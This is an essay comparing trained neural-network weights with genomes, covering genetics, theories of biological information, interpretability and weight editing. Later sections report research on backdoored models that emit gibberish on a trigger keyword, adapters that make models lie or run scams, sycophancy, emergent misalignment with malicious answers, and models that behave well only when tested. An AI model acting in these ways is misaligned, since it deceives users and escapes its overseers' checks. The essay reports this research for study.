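# Are the Weights of a Neural Network Like a Genome?

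## What genomes and trained networks store

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Numbers called weights govern these steps. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights, and a training procedure sets their values. A genome is all the DNA an organism inherits. No designer wrote it, and it shapes the organism's body and behaviour.

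Writers on AI often compare weights to DNA. Some do so only to explain what weights are. Others argue that because evolution shaped genomes without foresight and produced animals that pursue goals, training might produce networks with goals that nobody intended. Agency here means steering towards certain outcomes as circumstances change, and emergent agency is agency that no designer wrote in. The strength of such an argument depends on what genomes and weights have in common, and therefore on how each works.

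### From a gene to a trait

DNA is a long, double-helix molecule that carries a sequence built from four chemical units, the bases adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine (A, C, G and T). A gene, in the molecular sense, is a stretch of this sequence. Artiga (2024), in *Biological Information*, describes how a cell uses a gene. In transcription, the cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, a related molecule with uracil (U) in place of thymine. The cell then edits the copy and moves it out of the nucleus to a ribosome, a large molecular assembly. In translation, the ribosome strings amino acids together in an order determined by the RNA, and the finished chain folds into a protein.

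The ribosome works through the RNA three bases at a time. Each triplet, or codon, stands for one amino acid or marks a start or stop. For example, CGU gives arginine and AGU gives serine. There are 64 possible codons and only 20 amino acids, so different codons often give the same one. The table that pairs codons with amino acids is the genetic code in the strict sense. The pairings depend on adapter molecules in the cell, and different adapters would produce a different table. The evolutionary biologist Maynard Smith (2000), in *The Concept of Information in Biology*, gave the example of CAC, which codes for histidine although no chemical reason prevents it from coding for glycine. The philosopher Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, cautioned that some pairings probably go back to chemical affinities between early RNAs and amino acids.

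Building a body requires regulating genes as well as encoding proteins. Nearly every cell of an animal carries the whole genome, and cells differ because different genes are active in them. Proteins do much of this regulation by binding to DNA near a gene and switching it on or off. François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out an early case in bacteria. A repressor protein binds to the DNA and keeps the genes for digesting lactose off until lactose binds to the repressor and changes its shape, which makes it release the DNA.

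The fruit-fly gene *eyeless* shows how much one such switch can control. A mouse with two defective copies of its own version grows no eyes. In a 1995 experiment that Maynard Smith recounts, biologists transferred the normal mouse gene to fruit flies and activated it in the developing leg. A compound fly eye grew there. The mouse gene's protein switches on other genes that the fly already has, and these start the fly's own way of building an eye. It evidently holds no description of a mouse's eye.

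Development, the process by which a fertilised egg becomes an organism, consists of very many such events, along with cell division and signals between neighbouring cells. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) stress that sequence shapes form indirectly. Most traits are polygenic, meaning that many genes influence them, and most genes are pleiotropic, meaning that each influences many traits. The environment also matters. In crocodiles, for example, nest temperature determines sex. Biologists call the inherited genetic makeup the genotype, and the body and behaviour that develop under its influence the phenotype. Biologists have likened the genome to a blueprint, a program and a recipe. Mitchell and Cheney prefer to compare it to a generative model, a compact set of variables with a way of decoding them into new examples of a kind.

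### From a random number to an output

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit computes

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where f is some fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

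Take a single weight w in a language model. Before training, a random-number generator gives it a small value, say 0.013, and the model's output is gibberish. Then comes pretraining, the long first training on broad data. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only a piece of a word). A number called the loss, L, measures how badly these probabilities fitted the word that in fact came next. Gradient descent, the usual training method, computes the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss would rise if w grew a little. It does this for all the weights together and moves each one a small step downhill:

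w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.001, w goes from 0.013 to 0.011. The procedure repeats this many times on new text. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts the model to a particular purpose, changes the weights again, usually by the same method. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The model can still adapt to information in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning, but this does not change the weights.

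Setting a trained weight to zero and seeing which predictions change shows what the weight contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this one weight at a time in four small language models. For each weight, a separate language model read the passages where predictions had changed most and proposed a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it covered no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most a quarter. One weight mattered around speech words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

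Such tidy cases are a minority. The rules held up reliably on fresh text for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models, which were trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary, dense models. Sparse training also makes larger structures easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that the part of the network needed for a given task was roughly 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones with the same loss. A weight in an ordinary network, then, seldom has a single job that can be stated in a sentence, and looks more like a gene with small effects on many traits.

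A few individual weights have drastic effects, but even these do not work alone. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few "super weights" that earlier researchers had located in OLMo-1B, a model with 1.28 billion weights. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. Accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from about 61% to 27%, where guessing gives 25%. Predictions also collapsed in four other models when their listed super weights were zeroed. In five further models, the researchers zeroed the largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect. They also tried training only the top-ranked weights while freezing the rest, and accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64%. The gene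 *eyeless* is similar in that losing it severely disrupts the eye, but it cannot build an eye by itself.

### The record and the machine

When a language model runs, the computer multiplies its inputs by the weights, so the weights both store the results of training and take part directly in the computation. DNA, by contrast, is relatively inert chemically, which makes it a good store of information. Mitchell and Cheney describe its direct contribution as binding other molecules and bringing them together. The cell reads the DNA to make RNA and proteins, which in an embryo build new structures, including the cells that will read the genome next. Mitchell and Cheney say embryos must repeatedly build their own decoders as they develop, which they consider a crucial difference from machine-learning models.

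A file of weights does nothing without software that specifies how the units connect and a computer to run that software, just as a genome does nothing without a cell. But a genome includes the genes for the cell's translation machinery, as Maynard Smith pointed out, while a weight file does not describe the chip that runs the network.

An engineer who alters a weight can see the effect in the next output, whereas a mutation in *eyeless* in an adult mouse would come too late to stop the eyes from forming. Weights and genomes also differ in whether their effects can be used to change the stored information. August Weismann, who argued against the inheritance of acquired traits, could not imagine how a blacksmith's big arm muscles would alter his sperm so that his son grew big muscles too. Francis Crick later gave biology a molecular version of this argument, the central dogma, which holds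 that sequence information can pass from DNA and RNA into protein but cannot pass back out. Maynard Smith compared the arrangement to a CD player, which turns a disc into sound although nobody can make a disc by singing at it. Gradient descent comes close to this kind of reversal, because it uses the slope of the output error with respect to each weight to determine how that weight changes.

### Three senses of "information"

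Biologists routinely say that genes carry information, and people who compare weights with genomes tend to assume that both do. Saying that something "carries information" can mean at least three different things.

The weakest is about statistical correlation. In the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, one variable carries information about another if knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other. The average reduction is their mutual information,

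I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

which is zero when the two are independent. The same theory gives the capacity of DNA: picking one of four equally likely bases takes two bits, so a sequence of n bases can hold up to 2n bits. Genes certainly carry information in this sense, but so does almost everything else. Artiga notes that it runs in both directions, cannot be false and is found nearly everywhere. The gene for achondroplasia predicts short arms and legs, and malnutrition predicts an underweight baby. Griffiths added that the observer decides which factor is the signal and which is background. Television engineers once broadcast an unchanging test card so that the picture would inform them about everything except the broadcast.

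Maynard Smith wanted a sense of "information" that includes genes but excludes things like dark clouds. An observer can infer rain from a dark cloud, but the cloud is not dark because it conveys that. A weather forecast does take its form because it conveys that rain is coming. He argued that genes are like the forecast, with natural selection in place of the forecaster, because their sequences result from the effects they had on the survival of past organisms.

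The philosopher Shea made this stricter in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations* (2011). If selection favoured a gene G because it led to a phenotype P, and P was useful because a condition C held, then G has two contents, the statement that C holds and the instruction to develop P. Artiga's example is a gene for thick hair, whose statement is "the environment is cold" and whose instruction is "grow thick hair". The statement is false if the climate warms, and the instruction is not carried out if development goes wrong and the hair stays thin.

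Shea also requires a consumer, a system whose function is to respond to a range of genotypes with a range of phenotypes. A single embryo has only one genotype, so Shea locates the consumer in development across many generations of a lineage. This presupposes that DNA evolved to pass on whatever traits selection favours, and there is fair evidence that it did. Cells proofread and repair their DNA, and the genetic code seems to have evolved so that the most common copying errors yield amino acids with similar chemistry. Shea and Planer disagree about whether an individual embryo reads the contents of its genetic representations. Shea (2013) held in *Inherited representations are read in development* that it does, and Planer answered in *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?* that no acts of reading occur in development.

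An account that rests on evolutionary history does not fit the genetic code well. Griffiths observed that the codon CCC codes for proline even in junk DNA that selection never acted on, or when a biotechnologist has inserted it in the mistaken belief that it codes for leucine.

*On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) defends the narrowest view, that genes code for the order of amino acids in a protein and for none of the later effects. Genes can help to cause camouflage or cooperation without coding for either, just as a customer who orders an extra-large pizza may know that it will arrive late without ordering a late delivery. Godfrey-Smith supports this view with a thought experiment based on a real speculation from the years before biologists settled on DNA. In it, proteins serve as templates for their own copying, with the help of two-sided connector molecules.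 The cell's nucleus holds a sample of every protein the cell needs, and nothing is in code. Bodies could still develop, offspring could still inherit traits, and populations could still evolve, much as they do now. Godfrey-Smith treats gene regulation as a separate problem and leaves open whether cells contain anything like a program.

### The parity objection

Developmental systems theory, which grew out of work by Susan Oyama in the 1980s and by Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray in the 1990s, disputes the special status of genes. An organism inherits far more than DNA. The egg comes with membranes, organelles and chemical gradients. Its DNA carries methylation, a pattern of chemical groups that block transcription of the genes they cover. Cells copy this pattern when they divide. Some inheritance lies outside the body. A fire-ant queen founds a colony with the same social structure as the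 one that raised her, and experimenters who moved eggs between colonies showed that the nest's pheromones, not the genes, cause the difference in structure. Griffiths concluded that any defensible definition of developmental information applies to non-genetic factors as much as to genes, a claim known as the parity thesis. Oyama also worried that people who think of genes as instructions and of everything else as mere material tend to assume that genetic traits are hard to change, although diet and drugs can treat genetic diseases.

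The objection succeeds against correlational information, and Maynard Smith conceded this. His functional sense of information fares only somewhat better, because methylation systems are also products of selection and pass his test. Kim Sterelny and two colleagues had already accepted this, calling the informational role of genes distinctive but not unique. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry tried to distinguish genes by their capacity. DNA and human language can combine their elements into an unlimited number of heritable states, while methylation can only switch existing genes on or off. Griffiths replied that a large number of states matters only if the rest of the system responds differently to them, so the capacity belongs to the whole system.

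Shea's reply is the most useful for a comparison with AI because it lets us test each resource by asking whether it evolved to pass on selected traits. Hermit crabs need the empty shells of other species and primates need vitamin C in their food, but neither resource passes this test. The molecules that a mother fly places in her egg to guide its early development also fail. If an experimenter alters them, the change affects the offspring but not later generations. Methylation probably passes, and so may human children's habit of copying even the pointless steps of a demonstration, which chimpanzees skip. On this reading, genes share their role with only a few other things. In later work with Karola Stotz, Griffiths also rejected the strong versions of parity and accepted that nucleic acids have a distinctive role as templates.

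### Which senses fit weights

Weights carry correlational information about the training text, the order in which it was presented, and the random values the weights started from. This doesn't settle what the weights store, for the same reason that it doesn't for genes.

The functional sense is more promising, and Maynard Smith's own example, the board game Fox and Geese, comes close to a neural network. In the game, four geese try to corner a fox. A string of bits sets how much weight a program gives to rules such as keeping the geese in line. An engineer starts with random strings, tests each against an efficient fox, copies the most successful with random changes, and repeats. Maynard Smith held that selection put information into the final string, since nobody could tell from the string and the program's moves whether selection or an engineer had written it. Training likewise sets a network's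 weights according to the effects of their earlier values. It also makes sense to say that weights can be in error. A model may name a head of government who lost office after its training text ends, which resembles the gene for thick hair in a warm climate.

The fit is incomplete, though, because gradient descent calculates adjustments to one network rather than selecting among copies. Shea's consumer, which has responded to many inherited variants over many generations, also has no obvious counterpart in a single training run. To argue that weights represent things in the way genes do, one would have to show that a history of correction can play the role that selection plays for genes.

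Weights do not code for anything in Godfrey-Smith's sense. The computer uses each weight's value directly, with no table that matches values to parts of another kind. Weights look more like the protein genes he imagined, which store samples of the working parts. But he used that thought experiment to show that inheritance and evolution could continue without a code, so the lack of one in neural networks is a poor reason to reject the comparison with genomes.

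The parity objection applies almost unchanged to neural networks. Besides its weights, a model's behavior depends on its architecture (how its units connect), the software that splits text into tokens, and the standing instructions an operator places before the user's text. Developers often pass these on from one model to the next. Anyone who calls the weights a model's DNA needs to explain why these other factors don't count as DNA too.

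### When natural selection can work

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ, that their offspring tend to share those differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring each individual leaves. Biologists call differences that offspring tend to share heritable variation. Its ultimate source in organisms is mutation, a change in the inherited material. Selection ultimately favors genes that increase inclusive genetic fitness, which is the organism's success in passing on its genes, directly or through relatives.

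None of these conditions requires DNA. Shea cites European mistle thrushes, which prefer the kind of habitat they grew up in. One population came to prefer parkland, did better than the forest populations and expanded, though no genetic difference caused the change. But a new preference replaces the old one, so improvements cannot build on each other. Complex adaptations need a medium that keeps earlier improvements as new ones are added.

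The Fox and Geese strings satisfy all three conditions. A single training run does not, because it contains one network with no offspring, but networks can become part of a process that does. People copy weight files, fine-tune the copies in different directions, train new models on the outputs of old ones (distillation) and abandon the versions they like less. In work with networks, a mutation is a random change made to the weights during copying, and some experimenters introduce such changes on purpose. Whether any of this counts as natural selection depends on what passes from one version to the next and whether it affects which versions survive.

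### Seven questions

A writer who infers goals or agency from the comparison has to answer most of the following questions, but one who uses it only to explain what weights are can leave many of them open.

1. **What does the medium store?** It may be a record of what worked, a set of instructions or the working parts themselves.
2. **How did the content get in?** Selection among copies, calculated correction and deliberate editing leave different histories behind them.
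3. **What reads it?** A reader may build a new body from the content or just run it.
4. **What copies it?** Some media copy themselves with the help of their own products, and others wait for a person to copy a file.
5. **How does it vary?** Variation may be random, or something may steer it towards a result.
6. **What selects it?** Candidates include survival in an environment, a score that an engineer chose and the preferences of customers.
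7. **What is it about?** The answer may be a condition in the world, a trait to develop, or nothing beyond a correlation.

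## The claim that engineers know AI weights as biologists know DNA

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, use the comparison with DNA to argue that the makers of an advanced AI cannot tell what it will want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for people to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at every mental task. In the second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", they liken an engineer with a file of weights to a biologist with a sequence of DNA. Each can read every symbol, but neither can tell from the symbols alone what the grown model or organism will do.

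The argument starts with how developers make AI systems. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, billions of rounds of automatic adjustment turn random weights into a model that answers intelligently, although nobody knows how intelligence works. On this view, training a model is like giving a plant water, soil and sunlight, which takes little knowledge of the plant's DNA. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Soares for the magazine Persuasion, called this one of the book's key premises. Soares went further at Harvard in March 2026, saying that "AI behaves like an organism," according to the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026).

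The argument is that engineers cannot work out from the weights what a model computes or why, and therefore cannot know which outcomes a capable model will steer towards. The first claim is much easier to test, because researchers can take a network whose training they know and see how much of that training anyone can recover from the weights.

### How much biologists and engineers know

Few researchers dispute that large models are opaque. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" this problem. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally (interpretability), answered that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known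 this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim to the US Senate and later conceded that it wasn't true.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the opacity of neural networks by comparing them with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. Interpretability researchers' findings about neural networks are usually closer to a biochemist's suspicion that some protein plays a part in Parkinson's disease.

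A demonstration from late 2024 is an example of a good result for its time. Many language models then answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce had recorded which kinds of text activated each position inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and had trained another model to summarise the records in English. When Llama compared the two numbers, some of the most active positions were associated with the attacks of 11 September, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Once the researchers suppressed these activations, Llama answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but pointed out that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line Python program.

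Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biochemists understand internal organs far better than AI researchers understand their models, even though AI developers can read out every number in a network and biochemists can't read out the position of every atom in a body. They attribute this partly to the age and funding of the fields and partly to the difficulty of the problem. The comparison with DNA therefore overstates how well engineers understand weights. Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. This estimate deserves less trust than their broader argument because the range is so wide that it mostly conveys pessimism.

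The ranking also depends on what one asks the experts to do. A biologist can use the genetic code to work out which amino acids an unfamiliar gene encodes, without an experiment. An engineer doesn't even need such a table to state the arithmetic that a weight performs. Both have trouble explaining the higher-level effects of genes or weights. The novelist Sloan (2025), in *How the universe stores information*, saw the same disappointment in both fields. The map of the human genome had less impact than people predicted around 2000, because a gene may affect the shape of a nose only when several other genes are present. AI developers have the equivalent of a complete X-ray of their creations but find the image very confusing.

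Biologists now get some of their predictions from neural networks. Evo 2, a model with 40 billion weights that the Arc Institute and Nvidia released in February 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from 128,000 organisms. According to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, it can predict in seconds which mutations cause disease, while laboratory researchers often need months to find out. A biologist who relies on it may learn that a mutation is harmful without learning why. Similarly, an AI developer might predict what a model will pursue without being able to explain its weights.

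### Genes with many roles and neurons with one

A mutation in a fruit-fly gene left flies without wings, so biologists called the gene *wingless*. They later found a mouse version that can cause cancer when it mutates, and they now group the gene with similar ones from many species in the Wnt family. Hyperdimensional's *learning to love the inscrutable* uses the case to illustrate that "what does this gene do?" is a fuzzy question. The best general answer for the Wnt family is that it helps pass chemical signals from outside a cell to the inside. A single job inside the cell can thus have many effects on the body, which is one way pleiotropy arises.

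Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought that neurons, the individual units of a network, were messier than this, with a typical neuron responding to several unrelated concepts. They built sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split a model's activity into cleaner components. Findings from 2026 have weakened that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder components do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron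 Basis for Interpretability* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

This is compatible with Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's finding that hardly any single weight in an ordinary model follows a rule that can be stated and checked. A neuron in a language model typically adds up hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs, and its function depends on the whole sum. Similarly, a single base of DNA seldom has a describable function of its own, though the gene containing it may well have one. Neurons are therefore a better match for genes than individual weights are.

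Neurons with clear functions would give engineers something like a parts list. Biologists have had a list of most human genes for two decades and still cannot use it to predict the shape of a nose, because many genes affect that trait. A model's answer to a question likewise depends on many neurons in many layers, and a neuron with one function can contribute to many kinds of answer, as a Wnt gene contributes to many tissues. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of its work on language model parameters describes a further difficulty. Most of the field studies activations, the numbers that a model computes while it runs, but reading these does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. Explaining those computations also requires understanding the weights.

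Anthropic's interpretability team has lowered its ambitions accordingly. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and that the team would turn to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are progressing faster, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, though the team does not think them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A developer may therefore learn something useful about what a model is doing at a given moment long before anyone can explain the whole model.

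### Reading a network from its numbers

Researchers have recently tested how opaque weights are more directly, by giving a language model another network's weights and asking what that network does. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT started this work with a blog post on 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell from a small network's weights which game the network plays, write working networks number by number, and repair a faulty model.

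At the Alan Turing Institute in London, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the study in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Their results on writing weights come close to a comparison of crafted networks with grown ones. Astra wrote networks of 20,486 weights that play a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. In the network they examined most closely, about 4% of the weights are nonzero. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, each translated this network back into a Python program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the researchers tried. Ordinary training on the same game produces a network that uses nearly all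 its weights, most of them small, and it is very hard to isolate the exact function of any one component.

A neural network can be about as readable as a computer program if someone builds it from one. Breakout suits this approach because a few rules are enough to play it well. The approach works poorly for recognising handwritten digits, where Astra's written networks averaged only 50% accuracy. A trained network of the same shape reached 97%, and simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%. Goworek and colleagues tried only one task of this kind, but the result fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account, in which people resort to training for tasks they cannot write a program for, and training produces something that is hard to read as a program.

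Astra and Opus 5.5 had mixed success with trained networks. Both saw the weights of four game-playing networks three times and named the right game every time, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights. Much of this was easier than it sounds, because each weight in the first layer of these networks belongs to a known square of the board and a known kind of object, so a simple heatmap shows a person where the paddle or the maze is. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own choosing. In one, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra worked out that the player moves down past moving hazards to a target in the bottom row, but it didn't notice that the target fires the hazards. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it located all nine holes but missed that the player whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action.

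Some of the successes come from familiarity with standard datasets. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers and no tools. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes. Opus 5.5 correctly identified that the last layer separates four of the outputs (the vehicles) from the other six (the animals). When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Opus 5.5 still found the two groups but named the classes in the standard order, so it got every pair of classes it interpreted wrong. It also mistook a classifier of satellite images for one of animal photographs. Biologists, too, often guess what a new gene does from its resemblance to a known one, but they have better grounds for doing so because similar genes usually descend from a common ancestor.

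The most relevant test of the claim about wants is to plant a bad behaviour in a model and see whether anyone can find it in the weights. Goworek and colleagues trained language models of 190 million weights to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears, then gave Astra a poisoned model and a clean one as plain text. Astra picked the poisoned model in 10 trials out of 10 when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, but in only 7 out of 10, which is compatible with guessing, when they came at the end. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. Astra also compared 32 pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a language model. In 23 pairs it identified the adapter that made the model lie or run scams, but again it couldn't tell what the adapter did.

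Takehi and colleagues had run into a similar limit. According to Ahmed, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter its users. It succeeded after inspecting their attention patterns, which show how a running model draws on different parts of its input. Similarly, a doctor often learns more from a blood test than from a patient's genome.

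### Editing weights and editing genes

An article in the Hindustan Times compared the usual way of making models to natural selection, and Astra's repair of a faulty model to genetic engineering. The faulty model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 800 million weights. *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, describes the repair. Given a maths problem, the model tended to repeat itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, as it did in 85 of the first 96 answers. Astra could inspect and change the weights with Python code and could run the model on practice problems up to 50 times. It traced the repetition to a pattern that the model's 15th and 19th layers add to its activity, and weakened that pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500,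 a set of 500 maths problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on a test of following instructions.

The edit probably taught the model no mathematics. The share of answers cut off by the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, which is more than enough to account for the higher score. Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom repeats itself, and could raise its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. They concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but may not create a new one. Goworek and colleagues add that the gain for Qwen shrinks sharply when the model picks its words under different settings.

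Doctors in Philadelphia had made a similar repair in a human in February 2025. Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues reported it in *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (2025). An infant lacked a working version of CPS1, a liver enzyme needed to turn toxic ammonia into urea. In one of the infant's two copies of the gene, a single changed letter had turned a codon for glutamine into a stop signal, so ribosomes stopped building the protein too early. The team designed a base editor, a molecular tool that changes one chosen letter of DNA into another, and packed the instructions for making it into fatty particles that carried them to the liver. They tested it in cells, mice and monkeys before giving the infant a first dose at about seven months old. Over the next seven weeks, the infant could eat more protein, and the doctors halved the dose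 of a drug that removes nitrogen from the blood.

Both repairs worked because the infant's liver and the model's ability to do sums were each blocked by a single fault but otherwise largely intact. The editors differed in what they knew beforehand. The doctors could trace the fault from the letter to the codon, the enzyme and then the ammonia in the infant's blood, and they chose their target on that basis. Astra found its target by running the model and looking for the source of the repetition. It could describe the pattern it weakened, but nobody has given a separate reason for each of the 131,072 changes.

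On the other hand, Astra could try an edit, look at the result and try again, which no doctor can do with a child. The doctors did not count how many liver cells they had corrected, because they judged a biopsy too dangerous. Every copy of an edited weight file also contains the edit, but any children the patient has will not inherit the correction, because the doctors treated only the liver.

Successful editing is weak evidence of understanding. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) describes a fixed procedure that edits networks, including language models with 27 billion weights and more, without a language model directing it. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which frontier models edited the weights of weaker models directly. The finished edits did about as well as fine-tuning,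 and the sparsest changed only a few thousand weights. Editing added "legibility, not accuracy", because a person could find the change in the weights afterwards. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 tasks of reading, writing and repairing networks. The best models could read small networks and write simple controllers without running them, but they failed to patch language models and could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Genetic engineers need to make that last distinction, since much of their skill lies in knowing which diseases a single change can cure.

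### Narrow changes with broad effects

The infant's doctors could expect their correction to have limited effects, because the enzyme has a well-defined job. Developers who change a language model can be less sure of this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and does not mention the security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Another version, trained on the same code but with the requests rewritten so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, did not become malicious in general.

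This looks like pleiotropy, in that a change aimed at one trait alters many others. The likeness is looser than it first appears, because the narrow part of the experiment was the training data. Fine-tuning can shift any number of weights, so wide effects are less surprising here than they would be after a mutation in one gene. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues came closer to a small mutation in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the effect with a rank-one change to a single matrix of weights W,

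W(new) = W + b aᵀ

where a and b are two lists of numbers. Such a change can touch every weight in the matrix, but it adds only one pattern. The layer responds to one feature of its input, a, by adding one fixed direction, b, to its output.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause. They used sparse autoencoders to find a component of the model's activity that is associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text and becomes more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage. The fine-tuning resembles the transfer of the mouse version of *eyeless* into a fly's leg, because a modest intervention sets off something elaborate that was already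 there, here a character the model had learned from its training text.

The effects of emergent misalignment are more coherent than those of most pleiotropy, which matters for developers. Nothing about wings suggests that *wingless* also has to do with tumours in mice, and biologists had to discover such links case by case. The malicious answers of a misaligned model are consistent with the behaviour of a recognisable kind of person, so someone who knew only the text that models learn from might have guessed at such a link, although very few people did before the experiment.

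Coherent traits of this kind may be easier to find in the weights than the role of any single weight. The method of *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* starts with two fine-tuned versions of one model, trained to show a trait such as sycophancy and its opposite. If θ₊ and θ₋ stand for the full lists of their weights, the difference

d = θ₊ − θ₋

is a direction that corresponds to the trait. Adding a multiple of d to a model's weights strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait, often in situations unlike those in the fine-tuning. There is also preliminary evidence that developers can use such directions to notice a worrying trait during training, before they have found any input that brings it out. Geneticists do something similar when they add up thousands of small genetic effects to estimate a person's height. They get a useful prediction about the trait and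 almost no account of how it develops.

### From opacity to wants

These findings support a qualified version of the claim about opacity. Engineers can read parts of a network and sometimes repair one, but they cannot yet predict what a large model will do by examining its weights. They may still know more about its goals than this suggests, because reading the weights is only one way to learn about them. People bred dogs to herd and guard for thousands of years before DNA was discovered, judging a puppy's likely temperament from its parents and its behaviour. AI developers can likewise observe a model in many situations, monitor its activity as it runs and choose what it learns from.

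Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a dog breeder has an easier job than an AI developer. Their companion page defines the alignment problem in terms of an AI clever enough to find strategies its creators never considered, and a developer cannot watch how a model handles situations that have not yet come up. This is a fair reply, and emergent misalignment gives it some support. Betley and colleagues did not foresee from the weights or the training data that training a model on bad code would make it malicious in general, but they noticed it by asking the model simple questions. The worry is strongest for a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it. Astra's failure to find a planted keyword is more relevant to that case, because it suggests that inspecting the weights could not yet make up for what testing missed.

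Opacity also gives no reason to expect that a network will have goals. The trained digit classifier is about as hard to read as a trained game player, and it doesn't steer towards anything. Full transparency wouldn't guarantee that a model had the intended goals either. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that reading what goes on inside an AI does not automatically allow anyone to arrange it to their liking. An engineer might understand a model perfectly and find that it has an unwelcome goal that is hard to remove. Opacity therefore means, at most, that developers lack one kind of assurance about their models' goals. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a separate argument from human evolution to claim that models will have goals and that these will differ from the ones their developers intended.

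## Human evolution as evidence of what AI will want

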